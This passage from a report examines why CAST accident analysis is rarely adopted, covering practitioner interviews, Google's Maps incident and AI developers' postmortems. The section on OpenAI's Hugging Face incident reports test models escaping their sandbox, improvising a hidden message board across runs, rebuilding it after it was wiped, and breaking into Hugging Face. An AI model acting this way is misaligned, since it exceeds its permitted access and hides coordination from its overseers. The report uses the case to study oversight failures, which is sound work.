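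The interviews lasted 70 minutes on average. Underwood and Waterson asked people what they understood by a systems approach, which methods they used and why, what their ideal method would offer, and what stops practitioners from applying research. They asked about the systemic methods STAMP, AcciMap and FRAM as a group. FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. They interviewed people they could reach rather than a random sample, so the numbers apply only to the people interviewed.

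### Awareness

Most of the practitioners had not heard of STAMP, AcciMap or FRAM. Five confused "systemic" with "systematic", and another five could not define the systems approach. Of the 35 practitioners who listed how they kept up to date, about half relied on colleagues and contacts, and fewer than a quarter read the research literature.

Interviewees who had never heard of STAMP cannot have rejected it for being difficult, so many of the comments about usability describe what people want from any method. Awareness has probably grown since 2013. For example, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, now explains STPA in its training material and warns readers not to confuse it with CAST.

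Underwood and Waterson sorted the barriers by whether they hindered awareness, adoption or use. The table groups eight of their twelve main themes the same way, to help companies decide what to change. It also converts their percentages into numbers of people.

| Where the barrier lies | Theme | Investigators (9) | Safety professionals (17) | Human factors specialists (10) | Researchers (6) | All (42) |
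|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Not designed for practitioners | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 18 |
| Organization | Need for accountability | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Organization | Time for analysis | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Organization | Company policy | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Organization | Amount of training | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Research | Need for empirical validation | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Research | Too conceptual | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
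| Research | Poor communication with practitioners | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The groups overlap somewhat. Time, for example, depends both on how long a method takes and on how long an employer allows.

### Barriers in the method

When Underwood and Waterson asked people what they wanted from an analysis method, the most common answer was ease of use, followed by validity and useful output. Underwood notes in his doctoral thesis, *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap* (2013), that only 4% mentioned reliability. That is surprisingly low given how much research has examined whether analysts agree. But practitioners do care whether colleagues will accept their findings. One human factors specialist said that anyone who used an AcciMap to argue that a system was safe would "get laughed out of the room" because the method was so subjective.

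Underwood also had six trainee aircraft accident investigators try CAST at Cranfield University. They first investigated a simulated accident in which a train hit two track workers, examining the site and questioning actors who played witnesses. The following week, each trainee analysed the evidence with CAST. Underwood, Waterson and Braithwaite (2016) later published the trial in a journal as *Accident investigation in the wild*.

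The trainees rated statements about the method from 1 to 6, with higher scores for stronger agreement.

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Effectively analyses organizational issues | 5.0 |
| Takes an acceptable amount of time | 4.3 |
| I had enough training to use it effectively | 2.7 |
| Effectively describes the timeline | 2.5 |
| Easy to use | 2.5 |
| Easy to understand | 2.3 |

All six participants had trouble defining the hazards, an early step in CAST, and one needed three attempts to draw the control structure. The four who joined a later discussion all wanted a timeline in the diagram, even after a reminder that CAST has a separate step for one. They had expected the diagram to summarize the accident, but CAST spreads its findings over several documents.

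The low scores for ease of use may largely reflect the short training. The high score for organizational issues is also doubtful, because the trainees had collected little evidence about the organizations. Underwood thought it reflected their impression of the method more than their experience of using it. The score for time suggests that beginners can find CAST confusing but not too slow.

Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, interviewed 11 safety experts and held focus groups with 18 others. They selected people with relevant experience, mostly to discuss FRAM. Interviewees said that STAMP was thorough but hard to use, required a lot of information and suited researchers better than practitioners. Each comment seems to have come from only one person, so this is weak support for the Cranfield result.

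Practitioners in the same study also said that managers expect numbers to support a safety case. CAST is at a disadvantage here because it does not produce a probability. However, seven of the experts saw problems with methods that quantify human error, and some said the figures involved guesswork or were easy to manipulate. Adding a number to a CAST report might therefore please managers without improving the findings.

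There is some evidence that these methods are not unusually hard to learn. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA and two older techniques, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis. There was no significant difference in how easy the students found the three to understand or use. STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements, but also the slowest. However, the students had no preferred method to give up, and they were looking for hazards rather than explaining an accident.

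Another reply is to present the results better. MIT (2026) advises organizations new to STPA to provide two to five days of training, use an experienced facilitator on the first project, and give stakeholders a short presentation of the main findings, because long spreadsheets are not enough. It reports that the US Air Force followed these steps in one or two weeks before test flights of an AI-flown aircraft. CAST analysts could easily follow the advice about presentations, which would address the Cranfield trainees' complaint about output without changing the method.

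### Barriers in the organization

Many practitioners cannot choose their method. A researcher who trained investigators told Underwood and Waterson that people arrived eager to learn every model, then went back to employers who told them which one to use. Some accident databases also accept only categories based on cause and effect. One practitioner who had collected evidence for a systemic analysis had to translate it into those categories, which probably lost much of what made it systemic.

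Accountability was the most common theme, raised by 19 people. Some said they preferred to avoid blame or had instructions to do so, while others described strong pressure to find a culprit. A human factors specialist recalled an analysis whose main purpose was to judge whether a prosecution would succeed. An investigator said that managers who investigate their own industry's accidents avoid examining their own management chain. CAST is poorly suited to both purposes, because it does not single out one guilty person for a prosecutor and its analysis covers what senior managers did.

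Training depends heavily on the job. One full-time investigator described a two-year university diploma, while a human factors specialist had seen a week-long course cut to a day and a half. People in rail and nuclear power said that staff with minor investigation duties might get no training. A method that takes several days to teach is therefore impractical for many of the people who handle ordinary incidents.

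The main reply to complaints about time is Leveson's argument, cited by Underwood, that a longer investigation may be worthwhile if it means fewer investigations in future. This is plausible, but the investigator has a deadline now, and the organization might not save any time for years, if ever. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* adds that a company can reuse parts of an STPA analysis across products, which spreads the effort. Reuse is more helpful to a company that repeatedly investigates similar systems than to one investigating a single unusual accident.

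Official standards could require practitioners to use a method, or at least permit it. MIT (2024) lists standards and industry guides that cover STPA for cars, aircraft, defence systems and nuclear plants. Several are only guides or recommended practices, and none mentions CAST. An engineer could cite the list to justify using STPA on a new design, but it would be little help in arguing for CAST over root cause analysis after an incident.

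Regulators can also discourage new methods. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, collected the views of experts from American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, ICAO and NASA. The experts said regulators lack clear guidance on when to accept a new method. A company that finds extra hazards with a new method has little reason to report them, since that could delay certification and invite more scrutiny than its competitors face.

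### Barriers in the research

Practitioners often want proof that a method works, by which they mean something closer to a track record than to a controlled experiment. Consultants told Underwood and Waterson that using a well-known method helped them establish credibility with clients. One safety professional said that "validity comes very much down the line", after speed and whether others in the field understood the technique.

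Organizations are reluctant to adopt systemic methods that have no track record in industry, and the methods cannot gain one until organizations use them. Underwood points to two older methods that overcame this problem, HFACS in military aviation and Tripod Delta in the oil and gas industry. Researchers developed both with practitioners and tested them extensively in the field before the sponsoring organizations adopted them. Underwood and Waterson also recommend simulated investigations, articles in trade publications, and teaching systemic methods to the people who train investigators. Teaching the trainers seems the most promising, because practitioners learn so much from colleagues.

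Thomas and Van Houdt's project partly meets the demand for proof. The experts applied STPA to real systems and compared their results with earlier safety assessments and with problems that had appeared in operation, which they had not known about. They found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. However, Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt co-sponsored the project. Thomas also wrote *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (2021), the study of STPA at the American nuclear regulator. The two favourable evaluations are therefore not independent of each other, and neither tested CAST.

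Practitioners may not need CAST to think about systems. Underwood concluded from the Grayrigg comparison that investigators can also apply a systems approach with the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's model, so the gap between research and practice may be smaller than Leveson and others suggest. In *Accident Analysis Models and Methods* (2013), a guide for safety professionals, he and Waterson recommend systemic methods for complex systems, but the ready-made tool they provide is the Australian model.

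Karanikas, Chionis and Plioutsias (2020) surveyed aviation safety investigators for *"Old" and "new" safety thinking* and found that investigators combine parts of older and newer approaches, and that other factors influence their practice more than safety models do. If so, an organization might improve its investigations more by giving investigators better access to senior managers than by changing the method. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of organizations about CAST itself, so there is no reliable figure for how many use it.

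### Whether removing a barrier would help

Interviews are good evidence of the reasons people give, but people may not know what would change their behaviour. Lack of time is also easier to give as a reason than lack of interest. One safety professional said they had not looked for new techniques because the old ones had always worked. A shorter version of CAST might not persuade that person to try it.

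The Cranfield trial gives a rough idea of what happens when people are no longer unfamiliar with STAMP. None of the six trainees had heard of it before the course, and all had used it by the end. Of the four in the discussion, two said they would not be inclined to use it again and one might use the control structure diagram. Their reasons included an employer's required method, the resources STAMP needed, and reluctance to try something new in a live investigation. As with Google's STPA workshops, awareness alone was not enough for adoption, though the trial was tiny and its participants thought their training was inadequate.

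A better test would give some investigation teams training, others extra time and others a formal instruction to use CAST, then count how many in each group still used it a year later. Without such a test, the number of people who mention a barrier is a poor guide to how much removing it would increase the use of CAST. Underwood doubts that the gap between research and practice will ever close completely, because researchers can be thorough and try untested methods, while practitioners have deadlines and clients.

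### Which findings apply to software companies

The findings about usability and habit probably carry over well to AI organizations. Software engineers usually investigate incidents alongside their main job, so they are more like the part-time investigators in these studies than those with a two-year diploma. They also have familiar templates and learn a great deal from colleagues. Managers at software companies have the same reason as railway managers to keep investigations away from their own decisions.

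Practitioners told Underwood and Waterson that the information needed for a systemic analysis was not always available. This barrier probably applies in part to AI organizations. Software teams usually have good logs of their own systems, but they may also find a supplier's internal documents hard to obtain.

Regulatory barriers in other industries apply least to AI organizations. A nuclear operator may have to use the method its regulator specifies, and an aircraft maker has to consider how new findings will affect certification. Most software companies can change their postmortem template without asking anyone, which makes CAST easier for them to try, but no regulator is likely to require it. The effect of legal pressure is harder to predict from these interviews, because they mostly concern industries where an accident can also lead to criminal prosecution. A company that expects a lawsuit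 might still avoid writing down its organizational failings, whether or not it has a regulator.

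## Google's use of CAST alongside root cause analysis

Google changed how it studies incidents without a regulator requiring it, and it seems to have published more about STAMP than any other software company. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, still write postmortems based on root cause analysis, but for some major incidents they now also carry out a CAST analysis. The CAST analysis of an error in Google Maps is public in enough detail to compare the two methods on a single software incident. Most of the benefits Google reports, however, come from STPA.

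### How Google took up STAMP

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) says that Google has applied CAST to major incidents for the past three years, or since about 2023. Ruben Barroso, a site reliability engineer at Google, has used both methods there for five years.

Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss explain the change most fully in a 2024 article for USENIX. Google had long managed reliability with error budgets, which set how much a service may fail before its team must stop releasing changes. This works well for a web page that occasionally fails to load, but Falzone and Sloss argue that it does not work for privacy breaches or lost data, where the acceptable number is zero. Engineers also relied on diagrams of how data moves between programs, some with more than 100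 nodes. The diagrams were almost always incomplete or out of date.

Falzone and Sloss also criticize how Google explains outages. A typical postmortem describes a bug that combined with a missing limit to take thousands of servers offline. But the starting point of such a chain of events is arbitrary. It could be the server failure, the change to the limit, the introduction of the bug, or the decision years earlier to automate the task.

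Their main example is an outage in 2021. Google has a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service regularly uses less than its share. The program received wrong usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it did not notify anyone who might have objected. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

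The outage is a clear case of missing feedback, but Falzone and Sloss do not analyze it with CAST. They describe it in STPA's terms and do not ask which team should have designed the notice or why no reviewer saw that it was missing. They mention CAST only in passing.

### Gains reported for STPA

Google's most specific result comes from a system for showing road closures on Google Maps. After the design was approved, Theo Klein, a site reliability engineer on Maps, asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA on it. Klein recalls in Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that they found about three flaws in that time and that the developers asked for another session. Five engineers eventually found seven flaws in about 27 hours of combined work, including the time to correct the design.

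One flaw, simple in hindsight, was in how the software would update road closures. It would compare each new list of closures with the previous list and add whatever was new. If it failed to add a closure, the next comparison would show no difference, so it would never try again, and Maps might direct drivers onto a road closed for a parade.

Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) say in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* that this work prevented a major outage for every user in a region. Nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, but the flaw was plainly real. They also say that STPA has several times identified critical flaws weeks before those flaws led to a major outage. This suggests that the method can predict failures, but it also implies that the outages happened anyway, perhaps because nobody could make the repairs in time.

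These results are only weak evidence about CAST, because the road closure flaws were in a software design rather than in the organization around it. Klein and colleagues come closest to CAST's purpose when they say that STPA found additional issues in past incidents, but they give no examples or numbers. On its web page about STAMP, Google says CAST enables it to "supercharge our postmortems" but also gives no figures.

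### The misnamed cities

The Google Maps incident began when the company imported a dataset of city names from the US Census Bureau. In six states, the dataset included names better suited to statistics than to navigation, such as "Indianapolis city (balance)". The bureau uses "balance" for the part of a merged city and county that excludes the smaller towns that kept their own governments.

The dataset passed Google's evaluation, and Google published it. Users noticed the odd names, and some asked about them on Reddit. Google's staff corrected some names by hand and restored the earlier data. Once the names were right again, they wrote a root cause analysis.

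The RCA named two root causes. The first was that the evaluation tool could not detect incorrect city names. It led to four action items:

- automate the detection of naming problems in cities
- write instructions for switching on specific checks in the tool
- flag special characters such as slashes, brackets and colons
- block the publication of large datasets that contain naming problems

The second root cause was that the import policy did not specify a sampling strategy, so the specialists who evaluated the data had no rule for choosing which states to check. It led to three more items:

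- check prominent cities such as Indianapolis and Nashville
- set up a process for flagging large differences in city names and sending them to a person for review
- assemble a team to review high-impact datasets that could affect search in Google Maps

Most of these are good repairs. Flagging brackets would have caught every name containing "(balance)" in any state. Sampling is a weaker safeguard. With six bad states out of 50, a specialist who checked four at random would have had a 59% chance of missing all six, and would have needed to check 19 to bring that risk below 5%. Checking Indianapolis and Nashville would have worked this time, but the next dataset may have errors in less famous places.

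### What the CAST analysis found

The Maps database is at the bottom of Barroso's control structure. The geospatial data specialists are above it, and they evaluate datasets and update city names. The dataset import team gives the specialists their import policy and receives feedback about data problems and how well the policy is working. Engineering can roll back a dataset. An arrow for incident response connects engineering with the import team.

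The import team contributed to the incident by not updating its policy to detect problems confined to a few states. The team reasonably believed the existing policy would catch any problem in the census data, because earlier datasets had been uniform, so a sample from one place was a fair guide to the rest. The team had also never imported census data with city information.

Engineering contributed by taking a long time to roll back the dataset. The engineers did not think a rollback was necessary and were uncertain how large the problem was. Engineering and the import team also shared responsibility, so each could easily have expected the other to act.

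Barroso then identifies a systemic factor that affected all of these groups. Datasets had grown over the years, and the system for handling them had not kept up. The growth weakened three controls: the specialists' evaluation, the evaluation tool and the incident response. The untested catalyst at Moerdijk was a similar problem, since nobody had reassessed the risk after a change there either.

Barroso had presented the same case at an MIT workshop a year earlier. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025) includes the causes the RCA identified and some of its lessons learned, which makes it easier to tell which CAST findings were new.

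| Finding | Root cause analysis | CAST analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The tool could not detect wrong names | Root cause | Adds that the people importing the data did not know the tool's default checks were unsuitable for it |
| The policy had no sampling strategy | Root cause | Adds why the import team trusted the policy |
| Manual fixes and the rollback conflicted | Listed as something that went wrong | Adds that responsibility was unclear |
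| Engineers saw no need for a rollback | Not mentioned | New |
| Controls weakened as datasets grew | Not mentioned | New |

The RCA had therefore already found both weaknesses that let the bad names through. CAST mainly explained why people had tolerated those weaknesses, and it examined the response to the incident more closely than the RCA did.

The explanations could lead to different fixes. A company that knows only that its tool missed bad names will update the tool to recognize them. If it also knows that the import team relied on an old policy for a new kind of data, it can require a review whenever a new kind of data arrives. That review might catch errors unrelated to names, such as a misplaced city boundary.

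It is unclear whether Google drew this conclusion. Barroso's slides show the CAST improvement plan as pictures, without listing any actions, though he may have described some aloud. The 2025 slides give the plan three headings: evaluation, tooling and incident response. The RCA's plan had only the first two. The 2025 slides also describe CAST's recommendations as far better than the RCA's, but the only visible difference is the incident response heading. An obvious measure under that heading would be to name one person who decides on rollbacks. The RCA could have recommended this too, since its writers had already noticed the conflicting fixes.

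### Barroso's case against root cause analysis

Barroso uses the incident to make two broader arguments against chains of events. The first is that one event can come before another without being enough to cause it. The chain implies that if the specialists had found the bad states, Google would not have published the dataset. But Barroso gives a hypothetical in which leadership overrules a failed evaluation and Google publishes the names anyway.

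The second argument is that investigators choose where to stop. They could stop when they learn that the specialists missed the bad states, or they could go on to ask whether a specialist in New York knew enough to evaluate data for Washington State. Barroso thinks investigators tend to stop at an event that is familiar, easy to act on or politically acceptable, and find it hard to trace a chain of events back through a human decision. They also miss conditions that are not events, such as safety culture and how managers make decisions.

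Both arguments are sound, but some of the same criticism applies to Barroso's CAST analysis. The control structure includes nobody senior to the import team and engineering, so it cannot show whether managers put pressure on the evaluation or let responsibility become unclear. The Census Bureau appears only as a source of data. Leveson examined the catalyst supplier at Moerdijk, and examining the bureau in the same way would mean checking whether its documentation explained "balance" and whether anyone at Google had read it. The 2026 slides also do not examine what the specialists believed, so the question about the New York evaluator remains unanswered.

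These omissions may be due to the format, since a conference talk must be short and a company has good reasons not to discuss its managers in public. Even so, the published case shows CAST being used to find causes only in the relations between teams, not in senior management.

Barroso also makes the RCA look narrower than it was. A summary table in the slides describes RCA as "technical only" and CAST as "socio-technical", but the RCA's second root cause was a policy gap, and one of its action items created a review team. Falzone and Sloss write that Google asks postmortem authors to consider what would prevent a whole class of incidents. So Google's usual practice already includes some of what Barroso credits to CAST. A company with weaker postmortems might gain more from CAST than Google did here.

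### Two versions by the same analyst

The 2025 and 2026 versions of the case differ in ways that matter for reliability. In 2025, Barroso's control structure had boxes for program management, evaluation, engineering and a program that updated the database. In the 2026 version, the dataset import team replaced program management, the data specialists replaced evaluation, and the database updater was gone. Much of this could be relabelling to help a new audience.

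The engineers' reasons for the slow rollback changed more. In the 2025 version, they believed that a rollback might take a long time and that program management could fix the names quickly by hand. In the 2026 version, they believed the dataset did not need a rollback. This changes the remedy from a faster rollback, or better information about how long one takes, to telling engineers how many names are wrong.

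The accounts of the response are also hard to reconcile. The rollback comes before the manual fixes in the 2025 timeline but after them in the 2026 timeline. According to the 2025 slides, the RCA listed a "quick rollback" among the things that went well, while both CAST versions hold engineering responsible for delay. Perhaps the rollback was quick once somebody had started it. If so, CAST would have a real advantage, because it measured the speed of the decision to roll back, whereas the RCA measured the speed of the tool.

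An engineer who read only one of the two versions would come away with a different idea of what to fix than one who read only the other. This fits the finding of Hulme and colleagues that analysts often classify the same factors differently a month later. But the two versions are not a test of intra-rater reliability, because Barroso may have interviewed more people in between or chosen different details to present.

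### What a better comparison would need

This is one case, and an advocate of CAST chose it to demonstrate the method. Barroso does not report how many hours the RCA or the CAST analysis took, so readers cannot judge whether the extra findings were worth the extra work. No second analyst repeated the analysis. The slides also do not show whether similar data errors became less common afterwards, although Barroso writes in the abstract that CAST leads to "durable safety improvements".

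The order of the work also favoured CAST. The CAST analysis came after the RCA, so it could start from an established timeline and two known causes. Anyone who looks at an incident a second time is likely to find more, whatever method they use. A new analyst doing a second RCA might also have noticed that nobody clearly owned the rollback decision.

Google could run a much better test with its own incidents. For perhaps 20 of them, it could give the same evidence to two teams, one using RCA and the other CAST, and have both record their hours. Managers could then rate the recommendations without knowing which method had produced them. Measuring recurrence would be harder because serious incidents of the same kind are rare, and even 20 cases might be too few to show a difference within a year or two. But Google could at least check how many of each method's recommendations its teams had carried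 out.

### How far CAST has spread

Barroso does not present CAST as established practice, even at Google. The slides summarize the company's history only as more than 25 years of RCA. In 2026 Barroso added Everett Rogers's curve of how new ideas spread and placed CAST among the "innovators" at its start. Rogers defined innovators as the first 2.5% of people to adopt something, so the figure on the slide comes from his definition and is not an estimate of how many engineers use CAST. Google has not said how many CAST analyses it has completed.

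STPA is considerably better established at Google than CAST. The in-house courses that Holthaus describes teach STPA, as did the session that Thomas and colleagues ran for outsiders in March 2026. Participants in that session considered why an engineer might fail to roll back a faulty release. The exercise would be good preparation for analysing an incident like the one in Maps, but it does not teach CAST.

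In March 2026, Barroso announced that the second edition of Google's book on site reliability engineering would have a chapter covering CAST, as did Thomas and colleagues. *SRE book second edition* (Beyer and Huska, 2026) announced the book's release on 12 October, and *Google revises Site Reliability Engineering book for AI era* (Mitchell, 2026) reported it later that month. The chapter, titled "Safety Engineering for Software: Beyond Reacting to Failure", is the third in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

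The chapter opens with a 2019 outage in which people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. Beyer and colleagues call the postmortem very good, with a clear and complete account of the underlying problems and the sequence of events. Starting with a good postmortem is fairer than starting with a poor one, because it raises the question of what a new method can add to competent work. The chapter's introduction mostly emphasizes anticipating incidents, which is the purpose of STPA. But Beyer and Huska say the first edition was a bestseller that led many organizations to adopt Google's practices. The new edition will therefore probably introduce CAST to far more software engineers than the conference talks did.

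## How AI developers investigate incidents, and why CAST is rare

Apart from the Google Maps case that Barroso presented, no AI developer seems to have published a CAST analysis of one of its own incidents, though a developer could have done one without publishing it. Developers do investigate incidents, and since 2025 they have published several detailed accounts. These are the best public evidence of how they investigate, but a company chooses which incidents to write up and what to leave out. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about one of these accounts, Willison quotes the company as writing that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure.

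### Four incidents and CAST's questions

Four incidents have public accounts long enough to compare. One is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the second. Three infrastructure faults made Claude models give worse answers at times in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The other two caused errors in how the models chose each word.

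The third account is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had complained for weeks that it had become less capable. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate product changes.

The fourth incident was much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Models in separate test runs had used an improvised message board on an internal software service to share what they learned. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, together with a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

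The table compares the four accounts using the questions a CAST analyst would ask about an organization. Its entries are interpretations of public texts, so a second reader might fill in some cells differently.

| | GPT-4o update (OpenAI, 2025) | Infrastructure faults (Anthropic, 2025) | Claude Code (Anthropic, 2026) | Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers above the engineering team | Those who decided to launch, not identified | None | None | Leaders of incident response, not identified |
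| Their beliefs | Trusted test results over testers' doubts | Only engineers' beliefs | Only the product team's beliefs | Unaware of the message board's significance |
| Missing feedback | No sycophancy test | Tests missed the faults; complaints not linked to recent changes | Tests missed the faults; many staff used a different version | Early warnings did not reach the leaders |
| Management decisions | Launch despite doubts | None | A product trade-off, later called wrong | Restart of testing, not explained |
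| Systemic factors | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Several hardware platforms | None named | Weak escalation; fewer safeguards inside the company than outside |
| Recommendations beyond the technical fix | Behaviour problems can block a launch | Better use of users' complaints | Slower rollouts, stricter review | Clearer rules on who escalates, stops and restarts |

The row on missing feedback is the fullest, since all four accounts explain why the company did not notice the problem sooner, which is one of CAST's central questions. The rows on senior people contain much less. Both Anthropic accounts use "we" for everyone from the engineer who wrote the code to whoever approved the change.

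### What the Anthropic postmortems leave open

The 2025 postmortem includes an example of a flawed process model. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a fault that occasionally dropped the most likely next word. In August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which then began to affect users. A CAST analyst would then ask what evidence the engineers had for their belief, and whether anyone reviewing the change could have checked it.

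The 2026 account explains the three changes one at a time. Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking to reduce delays, cleared old reasoning from idle sessions to make them cheaper and faster to resume, and told the model to write shorter answers. Each change made the model produce or reread less text, and each made it worse at its job. An analyst looking for systemic factors would ask whether the teams shared a goal, such as saving computing power, that made such trade-offs look attractive. Anthropic did notice the pattern in its remedies, since it promised longer trials and broader tests for any change that might make the model less intelligent.

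In its September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run in more places. According to the second postmortem, its tests again failed to reproduce what users were reporting the following March, and overlapping faults again looked like random variation. This does not prove that the earlier promise failed, because the first faults were in the servers and the later ones were in a product built on top of them. But somebody should have asked whether the September measures covered Claude Code, and if not, why not. A postmortem that treats each incident separately can easily miss this question.

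### What OpenAI's Hugging Face report leaves open

The dates in OpenAI's technical report show that the company had several chances to stop the incident. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders connected the activity to the cybersecurity test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the models' activity crashed the software service, security staff took it offline and found evidence of a serious compromise. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day the models had built a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

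OpenAI adds that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A CAST analysis would treat this missing feedback as a starting point and ask why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have expected strange behaviour from a model taking a hacking test, in which case they needed better criteria for stopping a run, or they may have doubted their authority to stop it, which would call for a change in who can give the order. OpenAI also does not identify who approved the restart on 7 July or what they knew.

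OpenAI wrote that its report concentrates on technical lessons and that it was still reviewing its processes separately, so some of the answers may come later. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the post it wrote that they "should have". The post also lists weak escalation among the causes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report includes essentially no reasoning by OpenAI employees. The post quotes the models' reasoning at length. For example, many of them already had the answer to their task but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. They had read a public version of the grader, but OpenAI's version made no such check. This is an excellent account of a flawed process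 model, with evidence for where the flaw came from. There is no similar account of what the staff who let the run continue believed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research conducted an outside investigation of the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports on about 1,200 agents between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, so it cannot explain why warnings in May and June did not lead anyone to stop the tests. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and IANS's experts thought the postmortem left wider questions about governance unanswered.

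Most incidents get far less attention than this one. For ordinary outages, OpenAI publishes short write-ups with headings for the summary, impact and root cause. It attributed an outage on 25 July 2026 to an incompatible configuration update. Two days earlier, according to OpenAI, failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut off traffic to one region, and the provider's automatic defences against attacks then disrupted it again. The second disruption resembles Moerdijk, where a protective device also made things worse. A CAST analysis might add something there, but few customers would read it.

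### Methods named in public

Developers' safety frameworks set out how they will manage severe risks. In June 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found that these frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. This finding is about identifying hazards in advance rather than explaining incidents, and developers have had more than a year since then to revise their frameworks.

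In its August post, OpenAI said it was strengthening its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In September it announced a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case, and that safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks according to how much investigation it needs. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. These controls are useful, but they govern who responds and what the company discloses, and OpenAI has not publicly named a method for working out the causes.

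Outsiders have applied CAST to an AI system. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) sorted 100 incidents from a public database into seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The two Carnegie Mellon University data scientists then used CAST on a health system's algorithm for choosing patients who needed extra care. Its engineers had trained it to predict insurance costs as a substitute for medical need. Some groups use less essential care than they need, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

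Walsh and Schulker examined the algorithm, the engineers who built it, the administrators who approved it and the doctors who relied on it. They found that none of these people received feedback on how well the algorithm's choices worked in practice. They recommended publishing anonymized results so that others could monitor them. They also suggested giving doctors more say, but warned that this would help only if the doctors did not share the algorithm's bias.

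The analysis shows that CAST can produce sensible organizational findings about an AI system from public information. But its control structure omits the developer's senior managers, the insurers and any regulator. Walsh and Schulker also cite no interviews to support their explanations, such as the engineers' limited awareness of the medical context. A developer analysing its own system could interview its engineers.

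### Habit and quick repairs

The simplest explanation for CAST's rarity is that software engineers learn to write postmortems. Postmortem vocabulary is common. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) told customers that the company had identified the "root causes" and deployed a mitigation for each. Red Hat's *Better outage retrospectives* claims that most organizations have dropped the original form of root cause analysis and now improvise a search for all the contributing causes. Red Hat is arguing for CAST and gives no figures. If the claim is right, many engineers may think their postmortems already do what CAST is meant to do, and the table suggests they would be partly correct.

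Readers may reinforce the habit by rewarding technical detail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) collected reactions from other engineers. One at OpenAI praised the debugging, and a commenter on Hacker News criticized an apparent lack of unit tests. An engineer at Google DeepMind came closest to raising a management question, wondering whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the slower development and worse customer experience. But Google's engineers had the same training and read the same kind of postmortem, and some of them took up CAST anyway, so habit probably delays adoption more than it prevents it.

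Quick repairs are another plausible reason CAST is rare. Software companies can often undo a change within hours of finding the fault, and the pressure to investigate then drops. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic reversed the instruction to write shorter answers four days after releasing it. The lower thinking default lasted 34 days, mainly because the company first tried to make the setting easier to change. A factory that has lost a reactor cannot undo the damage quickly, and it can hold an inquiry during the months of rebuilding.

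The Hugging Face incident shows the danger of stopping at a repair. The work on 5 and 6 July removed exposed credentials, blocked a known weakness and, as a side effect, wiped the message board. This fixed the immediate problem, and testing restarted. But the models still had the same reasons to communicate, and the leaders still did not know that the models had been communicating. An analyst who had spent those two days asking who knew about the earlier activity might have found the team that noticed it in May.

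This explanation doesn't fit well with what happened afterwards. A rollback could not undo a break-in at another company. OpenAI paused some of its training, moved staff to safety and security work, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A CAST analysis would have taken a few hundred hours, which is trivial compared with that disruption.

### Specialists and rules

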